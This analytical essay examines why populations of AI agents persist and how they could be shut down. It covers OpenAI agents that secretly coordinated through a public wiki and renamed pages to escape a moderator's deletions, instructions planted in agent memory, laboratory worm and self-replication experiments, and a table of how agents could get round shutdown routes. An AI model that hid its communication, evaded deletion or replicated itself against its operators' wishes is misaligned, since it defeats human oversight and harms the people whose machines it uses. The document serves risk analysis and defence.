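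According to the timeline in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026), the agents began posting on DseWiki on 24 May, after making test edits on another wiki on 11 May. A volunteer moderator noticed on 2 June and started deleting what looked like spam. In the week from 16 June, the agents made about 13,000 edits. On 19 June they worked out that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, and began making backup copies with names starting with "ZZZ".

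All this activity stopped on 22 June, apart from a last burst on another topic on 1 and 2 July, so the agents had used DseWiki heavily for about a month. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, says roughly two months, which fits if it covers the time from the first test edits to the July burst.

Deleting the pages took far longer than posting them. Business Today (2026) reports that the moderator spent at least a few minutes every evening for six weeks removing pages one at a time, which added up to tens of hours. The moderator was the only person known to be doing anything about the agents in early June, and had no way to switch them off.

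OpenAI could switch the agents off, and probably did. The researchers who uncovered the episode saw that the edits stopped abruptly after visits from web addresses connected with OpenAI, and inferred that staff had found out and shut the agents down. If so, somebody at the company knew by 22 June. Seetharaman and Satter's sources said only that OpenAI officials had learned of it some weeks before September. Nolan notes that OpenAI didn't say in its statement when it found out. The public evidence doesn't show whether OpenAI failed to notice the agents for about a month or noticed sooner and let them continue.

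The public found out only because outside researchers, including Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, were searching the internet for unauthorised agents in late August and came across the edits. After Reuters reported the incident, OpenAI confirmed it and described it as misalignment, meaning that the agents had failed to follow human intentions. The researchers later found activity on other sites, at least 12 according to Fortune (2026), some of it from before and some from after the period covered in their first report. The behaviour may therefore have continued after the edits on DseWiki ended.

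The informed-removal test has different results for the agents and the pages they wrote. OpenAI was deliberately running agents, apparently for training or testing, and presumably wanted to continue, but it didn't want them to write these pages. The moderator would have deleted all the pages at once if possible, but they survived because removing them by hand was slow.

Judging by the messages, the agents' tasks had a time limit, and Willison thinks they were leaving answers to help one another finish in time. Each agent may have run only briefly, but others that started much later could read the pages it wrote. Stopping every agent on 22 June still left the moderator with thousands of pages to delete, and until they were gone, a new agent that found the site could have continued the earlier agents' work.

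### Harmful instructions in an agent's own files

Most agents have their own memory, so they don't need a public wiki to leave notes for later. An agent's stored files normally contain things like its user's preferences and what it did last week. They can also contain an instruction the user never gave, perhaps because the agent read it in a document and saved it, or because somebody included it in an add-on. The agent then reads that instruction each time it loads the file, as if it came from the user.

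The owner wants the agent but would delete the instruction if they saw it, so this is another case of neglect inside something people willingly keep. The instruction is also harder to spot than a worm, because it may be a single sentence of ordinary English and may have no effect until a particular subject comes up.

Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, separates the places where such an instruction can sit. It may be in the agent's memory, in the files it reads on starting up, or in a *skill*, which is an add-on that gives the agent a new ability. It may also be built into the language model itself by somebody who altered the model's training. Cleaning only one of these leaves the others as they were:

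| What the owner removes | What can still be there |
|---|---|
| The email or document that brought the instruction in | The copy that the agent saved in its memory |
| The language model | The memory, start-up files and skills |
| The memory | A skill or start-up file that puts the instruction back |
| Every file on one machine | Old backups, and other agents that share the same memory |

An owner who wants to be reasonably sure the instruction is gone therefore has to stop the agent and cancel its credentials, so that nothing more happens during the cleanup, and then rebuild it from copies of the model, skills and settings that are known to be clean. Wiping the memory is safest, but the memory is much of what makes an agent useful. Restoring it from a backup brings the problem back if the backup was made after the instruction arrived. Any other agent that reads from or writes to the same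 memory needs the same treatment before the rebuilt one is restarted.

Somebody could check one personal agent by reading its files. An OpenClaw agent's 50 kilobytes come to about 8,000 words, or roughly half an hour's reading. For a company with 1,000 agents, that would be 500 hours, and a tired reader might easily miss a sentence that looks like any other office rule. If the company had a record of where each stored item came from, it could delete everything that arrived from an untrusted source. Matsuoka calls this *durable-state provenance*, and the paper recommends it as one of the main controls. Another is to keep backups where the agents cannot change them.

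Contaminated agents can also contaminate one another. Matsuoka works through an example with two classes of agent, neither of which could keep an instruction going by itself. If each contaminated agent passed the instruction to an average of 0.5 others in its own class and none in the other class, the number of contaminated agents would halve every round. But if each also passed it to an average of 0.6 agents in the other class, the total would be 1.1, and the number would grow. In Matsuoka's own example the figure is 1.092, so 100 contaminated agents would become about 240 after ten rounds. Isolating the agents from one another and limiting what they can store lowers the figure to 0.381, which would reduce the 100 to about one after five rounds.

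Matsuoka chose those numbers to illustrate the method and did not measure them. Researchers have demonstrated most of the individual steps in laboratories, often with high success rates. But Matsuoka found no public record, up to 5 August 2026, of a dormant instruction spreading through many agents and then doing coordinated damage. Nobody has surveyed how many agents carry harmful instructions or how long the instructions stay there, so for now nobody can say whether they last more like Mozi's ten hours or Conficker's years.

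### A worm that ran on stolen computers

In the cases so far, somebody chose to start the agent. An agent could also install itself on computers without their owners' consent, as the Conficker worm did. In June 2026, researchers led from the University of Toronto showed in a laboratory that an agent can do this.

For Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, the test bed was an isolated network of 33 hosts, which included Linux servers, Windows machines and smaller internet-connected devices. They gave every host a common real-world weakness and let the worm run for seven days without human help. They did this 15 times. On average the worm copied itself to 20.4 hosts, or 61.8% of the network. It gained full control of slightly more, 23.1 hosts. (The paper gives that second figure as 73.8% of the network, but 23.1 out of 33 is 70%. The 73.8% appears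 to be the share of the 31.3 weaknesses the worm had correctly identified.)

The worm ran an open-weight language model, which anybody can download, on the more powerful machines it had taken over. No model company could cut the worm off, because it had no account with one. The owners of the hijacked machines paid for the electricity, so the worm had no expenses and met the break-even condition without any income.

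A worm that can look for a different weakness on each machine would not run short of targets as soon as Conficker did, and patching any one flaw would do much less to stop it.

The study shows much more about how hosts join such a system than about how they leave. Nobody was using the 33 machines, so no employee complained about a slow computer and no administrator tried to clean one. The researchers also knew that each host had a weakness, which isn't true of every computer in a real office. But they deliberately left out features that would have helped the worm hide, so a criminal's version might be harder to find.

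An infection that steals computing power may be harder to overlook than one that doesn't. A graphics processor that draws 300 watts around the clock adds about $260 a year to an electricity bill at ten cents per kilowatt-hour, and its owner may want to use it. The worm's copies on weaker machines depended on the powerful machines for their reasoning, so in a network with only a few powerful machines, cleaning those first should leave the other copies unable to do much. They would remain, though, and might reconnect if the worm captured another suitable machine.

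### Anthropic's tests on TV boxes

Cheap household devices draw less power and get less attention, which is why Kimwolf and XCPE lasted on them. They also have very little memory, so until recently nobody would have expected to run a capable language model on one. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, tested how far this limit still holds. They work on the Anthropic team that looks for dangerous abilities in AI models.

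In one experiment, a team bought 15 Android TV boxes for about $55 each and split a model with 26 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) across them because no single box could hold it. The model ran, but it produced only 0.39 tokens a second (Saxton, 2026, *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*). At that speed, a 100-word paragraph takes nearly six minutes. Running day and night, the 15 boxes would produce about 236,000 tokens a week, a tiny fraction of Muse's free allowance.

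The boxes were also on the same network. Few homes have 15 of them, so a hijacked group would probably have to work together over the internet, which would slow it down further. A smaller model needs fewer boxes. Zhou and Freeman report that a model with nine billion parameters got a language model running on eight of the nine types of hardware they tried.

In a separate experiment on copying, the team set up eight cloud computers to behave like Android devices, put an agent on one and told it to reach the rest. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, reports that GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight in four out of five trials. Smaller models could do many of the individual steps but not the whole sequence. When earlier copies left them notes, their success rate at setting up a working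 model rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones.

The eight-device test was much easier than a real attack would be, because the target machines required no password. The researchers had also removed some security steps, according to Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026). Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that Anthropic's own software started the agents and that the agents had instructions to spread. He wrote, "The experiment was engineered to succeed." Other critics pointed out that the model in control ran elsewhere during the tests, according to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026).

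That last criticism matters most for persistence. If the controlling model is on a rented server, the server's owner can stop the whole system. The TV box experiment showed that a model can run on cheap devices, and the cloud experiment showed that a larger model can make copies, but neither had a model that ran on cheap devices and spread from them. Anthropic's researchers describe the results as an upper bound and write, as Saxton quotes, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

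Zhou and Freeman expect the gap to close soon, and estimate that small models will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. The forecast is for a test with the difficult parts taken out, so a small model that passed it might still fail on real devices. Saxton tried a much smaller model, with one billion parameters, on the cheap computer that controls his lights. He gave it a list of three devices it could use, and it reported switching on a garage light that doesn't exist.

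Zhou and Freeman expect a real replicator to spread slowly for a worm, with the number of infected devices doubling every few days. That would still be quick compared with most cleanups. If the number doubled every three days, one device would become a million in about two months, given enough vulnerable devices. To hold the number level, somebody would have to clean about 21% of the infected devices every day, or about 13% if it doubled every five days.

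The number of machines infected with Conficker fell by 0.9% a week. Mirai is a fairer comparison because it infects similar devices. Assuming a constant rate, about 9% of the still-infected customers who heard nothing in Çetin and colleagues' experiment removed Mirai each day, compared with about 17% of those in quarantine. Removal at the quarantine rate would outpace a replicator that doubled every five days, but not one that doubled every three. Mirai doesn't survive a restart, and a replicator that did would be harder to clear.

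Anthropic advises making devices harder to infect and also preparing "to deal with a world where they are here to stay" (ABC News, *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices*, 2026). Securing devices is more urgent, because a TV box that has never been secured will be as open to the next program as it was to Kimwolf, whether or not that program contains a language model.

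## Which kind of persistence agent populations would show

Much the same agent can run on a hijacked TV box or through a paid subscription, so the program alone isn't enough to tell whether a large population of agents would last because people wanted it or because nobody removed it. There are reasonable arguments for both explanations, with different weaknesses.

### The argument for willing persistence

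This argument has three premises:

1. Running an agent costs money all the time.
2. Anything that costs money lasts only while somebody pays for it.
3. The people who pay are mostly people who benefit.

If all three hold, agents should behave like Bitcoin mining and last until the payers no longer think them worth the cost.

Small models on cheap devices somewhat weaken the first premise. A TV box that draws five watts uses about $4.40 worth of electricity a year, which hardly any household would notice. But at the speed Zhou and Freeman measured, an agent on such boxes might last for years and get almost nothing done.

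The second premise is true, but someone can pay for an agent without deciding to. A company card can cover a forgotten agent's bills for months. An agent with savings doesn't need anyone else to pay, and Spore.fun's survivor had enough to last for years.

The third premise is the weakest. When an agent runs on stolen computing power, the owner of the machine pays for the electricity and gets nothing back. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) considers both people who release such agents deliberately and agents that start copying themselves on their own initiative. Someone other than the machine's owner benefits in the first case, but perhaps nobody does in the second.

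Agents that fund themselves are harder to classify. An early definition of autonomous replication, in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023), requires an agent to make money, use it to get more computing power, and install itself on new systems. It counts both freelance work and cybercrime as ways to make money. Freelance customers get something in return, unlike fraud victims, but even satisfied ones want the work rather than the agent and would readily buy from someone else.

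The argument works best where whoever pays for the agent also reads the bill and can stop the agent. That describes OpenClaw's committed users and most subscribers to OpenAI's Dots fairly well. It also describes Meta, which knows it is paying for much of Muse's use.

### The argument for neglect

The opposing argument also has three premises:

1. Starting an agent is cheap and easy.
2. Attention is scarce, so people lose track of agents they have started.
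3. Most of the harm from a forgotten agent falls on somebody else.

Some software already makes it easy to forget an agent. In *Prime Agent* (2026), which describes a system for running agents, a background program controls each session, and closing the window leaves the session running. This is sensible, since nobody wants a long job to die when they shut their laptop. But it means the user has to remember to stop the agent. (A session with nothing to do goes idle, so a forgotten one needn't cost much.)

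The number of forgotten agents running at any time depends on how long they last as well as how often people forget them. Suppose a company starts 20 agents a month and forgets one in ten of them. If a forgotten agent runs for 18 months on average, the company will eventually have about 36 running at any time (2 × 18). If something stops them after three months on average, the company will have about six.

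A credit limit could stop such agents. An agent that makes a one-cent check twice an hour uses up $50 of prepaid credit in about three and a half months, or in about ten days if each check costs ten cents. But many owners turn on automatic top-ups so that a useful agent doesn't stop in the middle of a job, and then the limit no longer protects them. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, recommend hard limits on each agent's total use of resources and on how fast it can act, though they admit that choosing the limits isn't easy.

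Expiring credentials could work the same way. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) favours giving each agent a permanent identity record but only brief, narrow permissions. If permissions last 30 days and a person has to renew them, a forgotten agent loses its access within a month. If software renews them, the agent keeps its access even though nobody is paying attention. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) warns that even after an agent's permissions are revoked, it may still be registered, other systems may still be set up to trust it, and it may have passed some of its authority on to other agents.

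An agent set up to call one particular model stops working when the provider retires that model. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) describes a design that avoids this by storing an agent's identity and memory separately from its model and server, so that the model or server can be replaced. If the switch to a new model is automatic, a forgotten agent will keep running as easily as a valued one.

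That design also has to handle copies. If somebody copies an agent's folder to two servers, both copies have the same identifier, but they can't both safely act as the original. One remedy is a lease that gives authority to one copy at a time. A lease that expired unless a person renewed it would also be a decent off switch.

All three limits have the same weakness. Automatic payment, renewal and replacement, which make an agent more reliable for an owner who wants it, also keep it running after its owner has forgotten it. Without this automation, most forgotten agents would probably stop within months.

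The third premise, about harm to others, is less true of office agents than of botnets, because an office agent's owner gets a bill. It applies much more to a hijacked device that runs its own model. Such a device has no account that can run out of credit and no provider that can retire its model, so the argument that neglect keeps systems running is strongest there.

### Agents that carry on without an owner

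Once defenders had cut Conficker off from its authors, it could only keep spreading. But an agent chooses its next step from its stored instructions and whatever it finds, so it can keep doing new things after its owner has gone. The agents on DseWiki changed how they named their pages to get around the moderator's deletions, apparently without being told to.

This changes what defenders achieve when they cut a connection:

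| What defenders cut off | Conficker | Agent using a company's model | Agent carrying its own model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner or operator | Spreads, but gets no new orders | Goes on choosing actions | Goes on choosing actions |
| The model provider | No effect | Stops unless it can switch to another model | No effect |
| The internet | Spreads on local networks and USB sticks | Stops | Can act only on the local network |

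An agent's dependence on a company's model is a real advantage for defenders, though open-weight models reduce it.

An ownerless agent may still become useless. Websites change and passwords expire, and the agent may pile up mistakes in its memory until it can't finish anything. Nobody has followed a large group of ownerless agents long enough to find out how often this happens.

### When waiting is good enough

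A slow natural decline can be acceptable if each remaining host does little harm. Let h be the harm that one host does to other people each week, γ the weekly rate of decline and c the cost of removing the program from one host. If nobody intervenes, each host does an average of h ÷ γ in harm before it leaves, so waiting is cheaper when

h ÷ γ < c.

At Conficker's median rate of 0.009 a week, a host stays infected for another 111 weeks on average. If removal costs $20 a machine, waiting is cheaper as long as each machine does less than 18 cents' worth of harm a week. A worm with no operator and no harmful function might well do less than that, but a machine that sends fraudulent email would almost certainly do more.

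That sum depends on the harm per host staying constant, which is a reasonable assumption for a worm that can't change. An agent might do more damage over time, for instance by switching to a better model. If the harm per host grows by a fraction g each week, the total becomes h ÷ (γ − g). With growth of 0.5% a week, or about 30% a year, each host does 2.25 times as much total harm, and the 18-cent limit falls to eight cents. If g is as large as γ, the total never levels off.

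Waiting also makes sense only if the agents can't copy themselves faster than they disappear, nobody else can take them over, and they have no money or working passwords. A forgotten agent that summarises the news for an inbox nobody reads easily meets these conditions, but a forgotten sales agent with access to the customer database doesn't, however slowly it works.

### Paying the host to keep the agent

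An agent population that started on neglected hosts could turn some of the hosts' controllers into willing participants by offering them a share of its income, provided the controllers knew what the agents were doing.

Botnet operators rarely make such offers, because an offer tells the owner that the device is infected, which most owners would never have noticed. Paying owners is also expensive compared with infecting new devices. If 5% of hosts are lost each week and a new one costs $2 to infect, keeping a host is worth at most ten cents a week to the operator, which is too little to persuade many owners.

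Paying the owner makes more sense when a machine is hard to replace. If replacing a computer with a powerful graphics processor would cost $500, and the risk of losing it is again 5% a week, the operator could pay the owner up to $25 a week to keep it, which would more than cover the roughly $5 of electricity. So a self-funding population would probably try to go unnoticed on TV boxes and pay the owners of the few machines that did most of its reasoning.

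Persuading people to keep an agent running costs less than paying them to do it. The users who campaigned for GPT-4o were unpaid, and Hu and Fangting expect some ownerless agents to find defenders too. They compare these agents to America's mustangs, feral horses that the law protects, while the authorities try to eradicate feral pigs. People might come to see an old, harmless-looking agent as wildlife and object to its removal.

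Either way, the population gets harder to shut down. Police could no longer assume that every owner wanted the agent gone, and owners who earned money from it or had grown fond of it might hide it or reinstall it.

### What selection among copies would favour

If copies of an agent differ slightly and pass on those differences when they copy themselves, the versions that last longest and copy themselves most will become more common. This can happen without anyone planning it, and the agents don't need to want to survive.

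The version that copies itself fastest won't always become the most common. Suppose one version starts ten new copies a week for every 100 running and loses eight, while a second starts nine and loses four. The first grows by 2% a week and the second by 5%. If the second begins as one copy in every 100, it will outnumber the first after about three years.

The traits that help a version last depend on why its hosts keep running it. On neglected hosts, copies that use little power and cause no visible trouble will tend to last, because owners remove the ones they notice. On willing hosts, the copies that people find useful or likeable will last, including those that only seem useful. Being cheap to run and able to work with several models helps on both kinds of host. Neither kind favours copies that do what the original owner intended once that owner has stopped checking.

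Hu and Fangting point out that feral animals do harm because they are good at surviving, not because something has gone wrong with them. Free-ranging cats kill at least 1.3 billion birds a year in the United States, using the same hunting skills that once made them useful in barns.

The comparison has limits. Selection requires variation, which exact copies lack, and many random changes to an agent's files would break it. People also choose which agents to copy, and they can favour well-behaved ones. Spore.fun is the nearest thing to a field test, but it had only 13 descendants, and its developers kept intervening.

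### Rogue replication and the routes to shutdown

METR, a research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published an analysis of rogue replication in 2024. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) writes that the analysis concerns AI systems that might obtain computing power, copy themselves to new servers and adapt when people tried to shut them down. Barnett adds that some of these systems could spread widely without being able to do large-scale harm.

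*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey that draws on METR's analysis, goes further and concludes, too strongly, that shutting down servers becomes ineffective once an AI can replicate reliably. Reliable copying is only half of the replication condition, and defenders can still win if they remove copies faster than new ones start. Shutting down servers one at a time would probably fail, but police took down Emotet by acting on the whole network at once.

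If such agents rented their servers under false names, the hosting companies would be neglectful hosts in the sense used here, since most would close the accounts if they knew. Defenders would then have four main routes to shutdown:

| Route | When it works | How an agent could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting companies close the account | The agent uses an ordinary cloud server | Move to hijacked devices, or to a host that doesn't ask questions |
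| Model providers refuse its requests | It depends on one company's model | Switch provider or run an open-weight model |
| Banks and exchanges freeze its money | It uses cards or dollar-pegged coins | Use other cryptocurrencies, or steal what it needs |
| Defenders exploit a flaw in the agent's own software | Many copies run the same unpatched version | Install the patch |

The agents have to be found before any of this can happen, and finding them may be the hardest part. A server that runs an agent looks much like thousands of others that send requests to a language model all day. Identity checks would help, and *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests them for cloud companies, online financial services and freelance sites such as Upwork. It also notes that an AI confined to data centres is fairly simple to shut down, while one that has spread to personal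 computers is much harder.

The routes work better together. If each route independently reached 70% of the agents, the first three would leave about 3% running. But an agent that avoids identity checks when it rents a server probably avoids them when it handles money too, so the real figure would be higher. Somebody would also have to coordinate the companies. Reid and colleagues observe that no central authority can enforce a shutdown across everyone's agents on the open internet, and list this as one of the conditions that make rogue replication possible.

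### RAND's last resorts

If those routes failed and the agents threatened a catastrophe, a government might consider much more drastic options. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper for the American research organisation RAND, examined the three that the United States might be able to carry out quickly, alone and with worldwide effect.

One option is to explode nuclear weapons at high altitude, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Each explosion would do this over roughly 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 of them. A metal building without windows weakens the pulse tenfold, and many data centres would offer some protection. The pulse could also wreck the power grid that people would need to fight back, and other nuclear powers might take the explosions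 for the start of a war.

Another option is to shut down the internet. Twelve organisations, nine of them headquartered in the United States, run the root servers of the system that turns web addresses into numerical ones. Turning those servers off would break most lookups after about a day, when stored copies expired. But an AI could store the numerical addresses and do without the system. Attacking the routes that data takes would mean controlling most of the largest network companies, many of them abroad. Cutting cables would be even slower, because more than 600 undersea cables are in use or planned.

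The last option is to release other AI programs. Some would be "digital vermin" that spread from machine to machine and use up the computing power the rogue AI needs. Others would hunt for the rogue AI and delete it. A hunter could have whole data centres to itself, while the rogue AI would have to find computing power on scattered devices. But people would have to keep control of the hunter, and the restrictions needed to do so might make it too weak to defeat the rogue AI.

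Vermeer thinks the AI tools are the most promising of the three options, though highly speculative, and concludes that none is reliable. The study deliberately leaves out both local measures, such as cutting power to a data centre, and attempts to persuade or deter the AI. So it shows that these last resorts are poor, but not that a rogue population would be unstoppable.

None of the three gives anyone who controls a host a reason to remove the agent. An internet shutdown would stop copies from spreading between sites, but Conficker has lasted longest on networks with no internet connection. Vermeer treats a kill switch for digital vermin as optional, because the rogue AI might find it and use it. Without one, the vermin could themselves stay on neglected machines for years after the emergency.

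Governments would also need to know who, if anyone, was running the agents. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercises, participants playing senior American security officials responded to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Working out who was responsible proved key to deciding on an international response. Police can arrest an operator if there is one, but otherwise an arrest or a threat against another country achieves nothing and may start a second crisis.

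### Critch's production web

The AI researcher Andrew Critch describes a population of AI systems that nobody neglects and nobody can stop. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, companies start using software that manages staff and makes decisions, and those that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies begin trading mainly with one another, too fast for regulators to follow, and sell people plenty of cheap goods. By the time everyone agrees that this "production web" is harming humanity, people depend on it to live. In one version, governments could shut it down only by fighting a civil war against the companies and the people who need them. Eventually the companies use up resources that humans need, such as drinking water, and humanity dies out.

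The web persists because the companies' owners know what they are running and willingly keep it for the profit. Its customers are more like the refinery managers, who would like to get rid of their old software but can't work without it.

Critch argues that the outcome doesn't depend on any particular company. He compares it to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler soon catches up. Bitcoin's difficulty adjustment has a similar effect, since the miners who stay collect the income of those who leave. A company that gave up its automated managers would lose customers to its rivals. Closing one company at a time would therefore do little, and it might be easier to change the rules for all of them.

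A sceptic can ask why the owners would let this happen, since software that did what they wanted would warn them of the danger, and they could spend their profits on clean water. One answer is that a board that stops to check every decision loses business to boards that don't, so none can afford to slow down alone, though all might prefer to slow down together. That explains why the companies would carry on for some time. It explains less convincingly why they would carry on until everyone was dead, because at some point the owners would surely rather lose money.

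The claim about persistence doesn't depend on extinction, because competition could keep harmful automation going for many years even if people eventually stopped it. But competition doesn't always push standards down, and Critch cites research on industries where it has pushed them up.

Barnett makes a related argument about government. As more of the economy comes to rely on AI, and more people use it as a companion, restricting it will cost more and meet more opposition, though job losses could lead the public to support restrictions. Barnett proposes restricting the training of more powerful models while letting people keep using existing ones that aren't catastrophically dangerous. That should make the policy easier to accept, and it would also leave today's agents running.

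### Shutting down a mixed population

To see how the two sets of measures would work on the same program, suppose there are 10,000 copies of an agent that makes money by posting fake product reviews. Half belong to people who want the income, and 2,000 belong to people who tried the agent and forgot about it. Another 2,500 run their own small model on hijacked devices, and the remaining 500 pay for their own servers from cryptocurrency wallets.

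Governments could pressure the people and companies that keep the agents supplied. Model providers would refuse the agents' requests, payment companies would close the accounts that receive the money, and police would warn owners of fines. Suppose four-fifths of the willing owners quit and the rest switch to open-weight models at home. Nine-tenths of the forgotten agents stop because they can't reach a model, half of the self-funding ones run out of money, and the hijacked devices carry on as before.

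Governments could instead focus on removal. Hosting companies would contact customers with inactive accounts, internet providers would quarantine homes with infected devices, and police would send a deletion command to hijacked devices. Suppose this removes 90% of the forgotten and hijacked copies and 60% of the self-funding ones, but none of the copies whose owners want them.

| Copies running | At the start | After pressure only | After removal only | After both |
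|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner wants it | 5,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| Owner forgot it | 2,000 | 200 | 200 | 20 |
| Hijacked device | 2,500 | 2,500 | 250 | 250 |
| Pays its own way | 500 | 250 | 200 | 100 |
| Total | 10,000 | 3,950 | 5,650 | 1,370 |

Pressure alone or removal alone leaves thousands of copies. After pressure, nearly two-thirds of the remaining copies are on hijacked devices, and after removal, almost nine-tenths belong to people who want them. Forgotten agents are the easiest to deal with, because either approach stops most of them.

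After both measures, nearly three-quarters of the remaining copies have willing owners, but the 250 on hijacked devices may be more urgent. If they could double every five days, they would number 2,500 again in about 17 days. The devices have to be secured when the deletion command is sent, or the work will be wasted. The willing owners are less likely to multiply that fast, but with fewer fake reviews on the market, each of them might earn more.

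A ban announced months ahead would give willing owners time to save copies and change models, and would give any operator time to find new hosts.

Even if further work stopped all 1,370, some former owners would still have the files that define the agent, which are small enough to email. Refilling a wallet could pay for a server again, if the agent's files were still stored there. The open-weight models would still be on thousands of disks. The largest take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Barnett notes that nobody yet knows how to verify that every copy of a model is gone.
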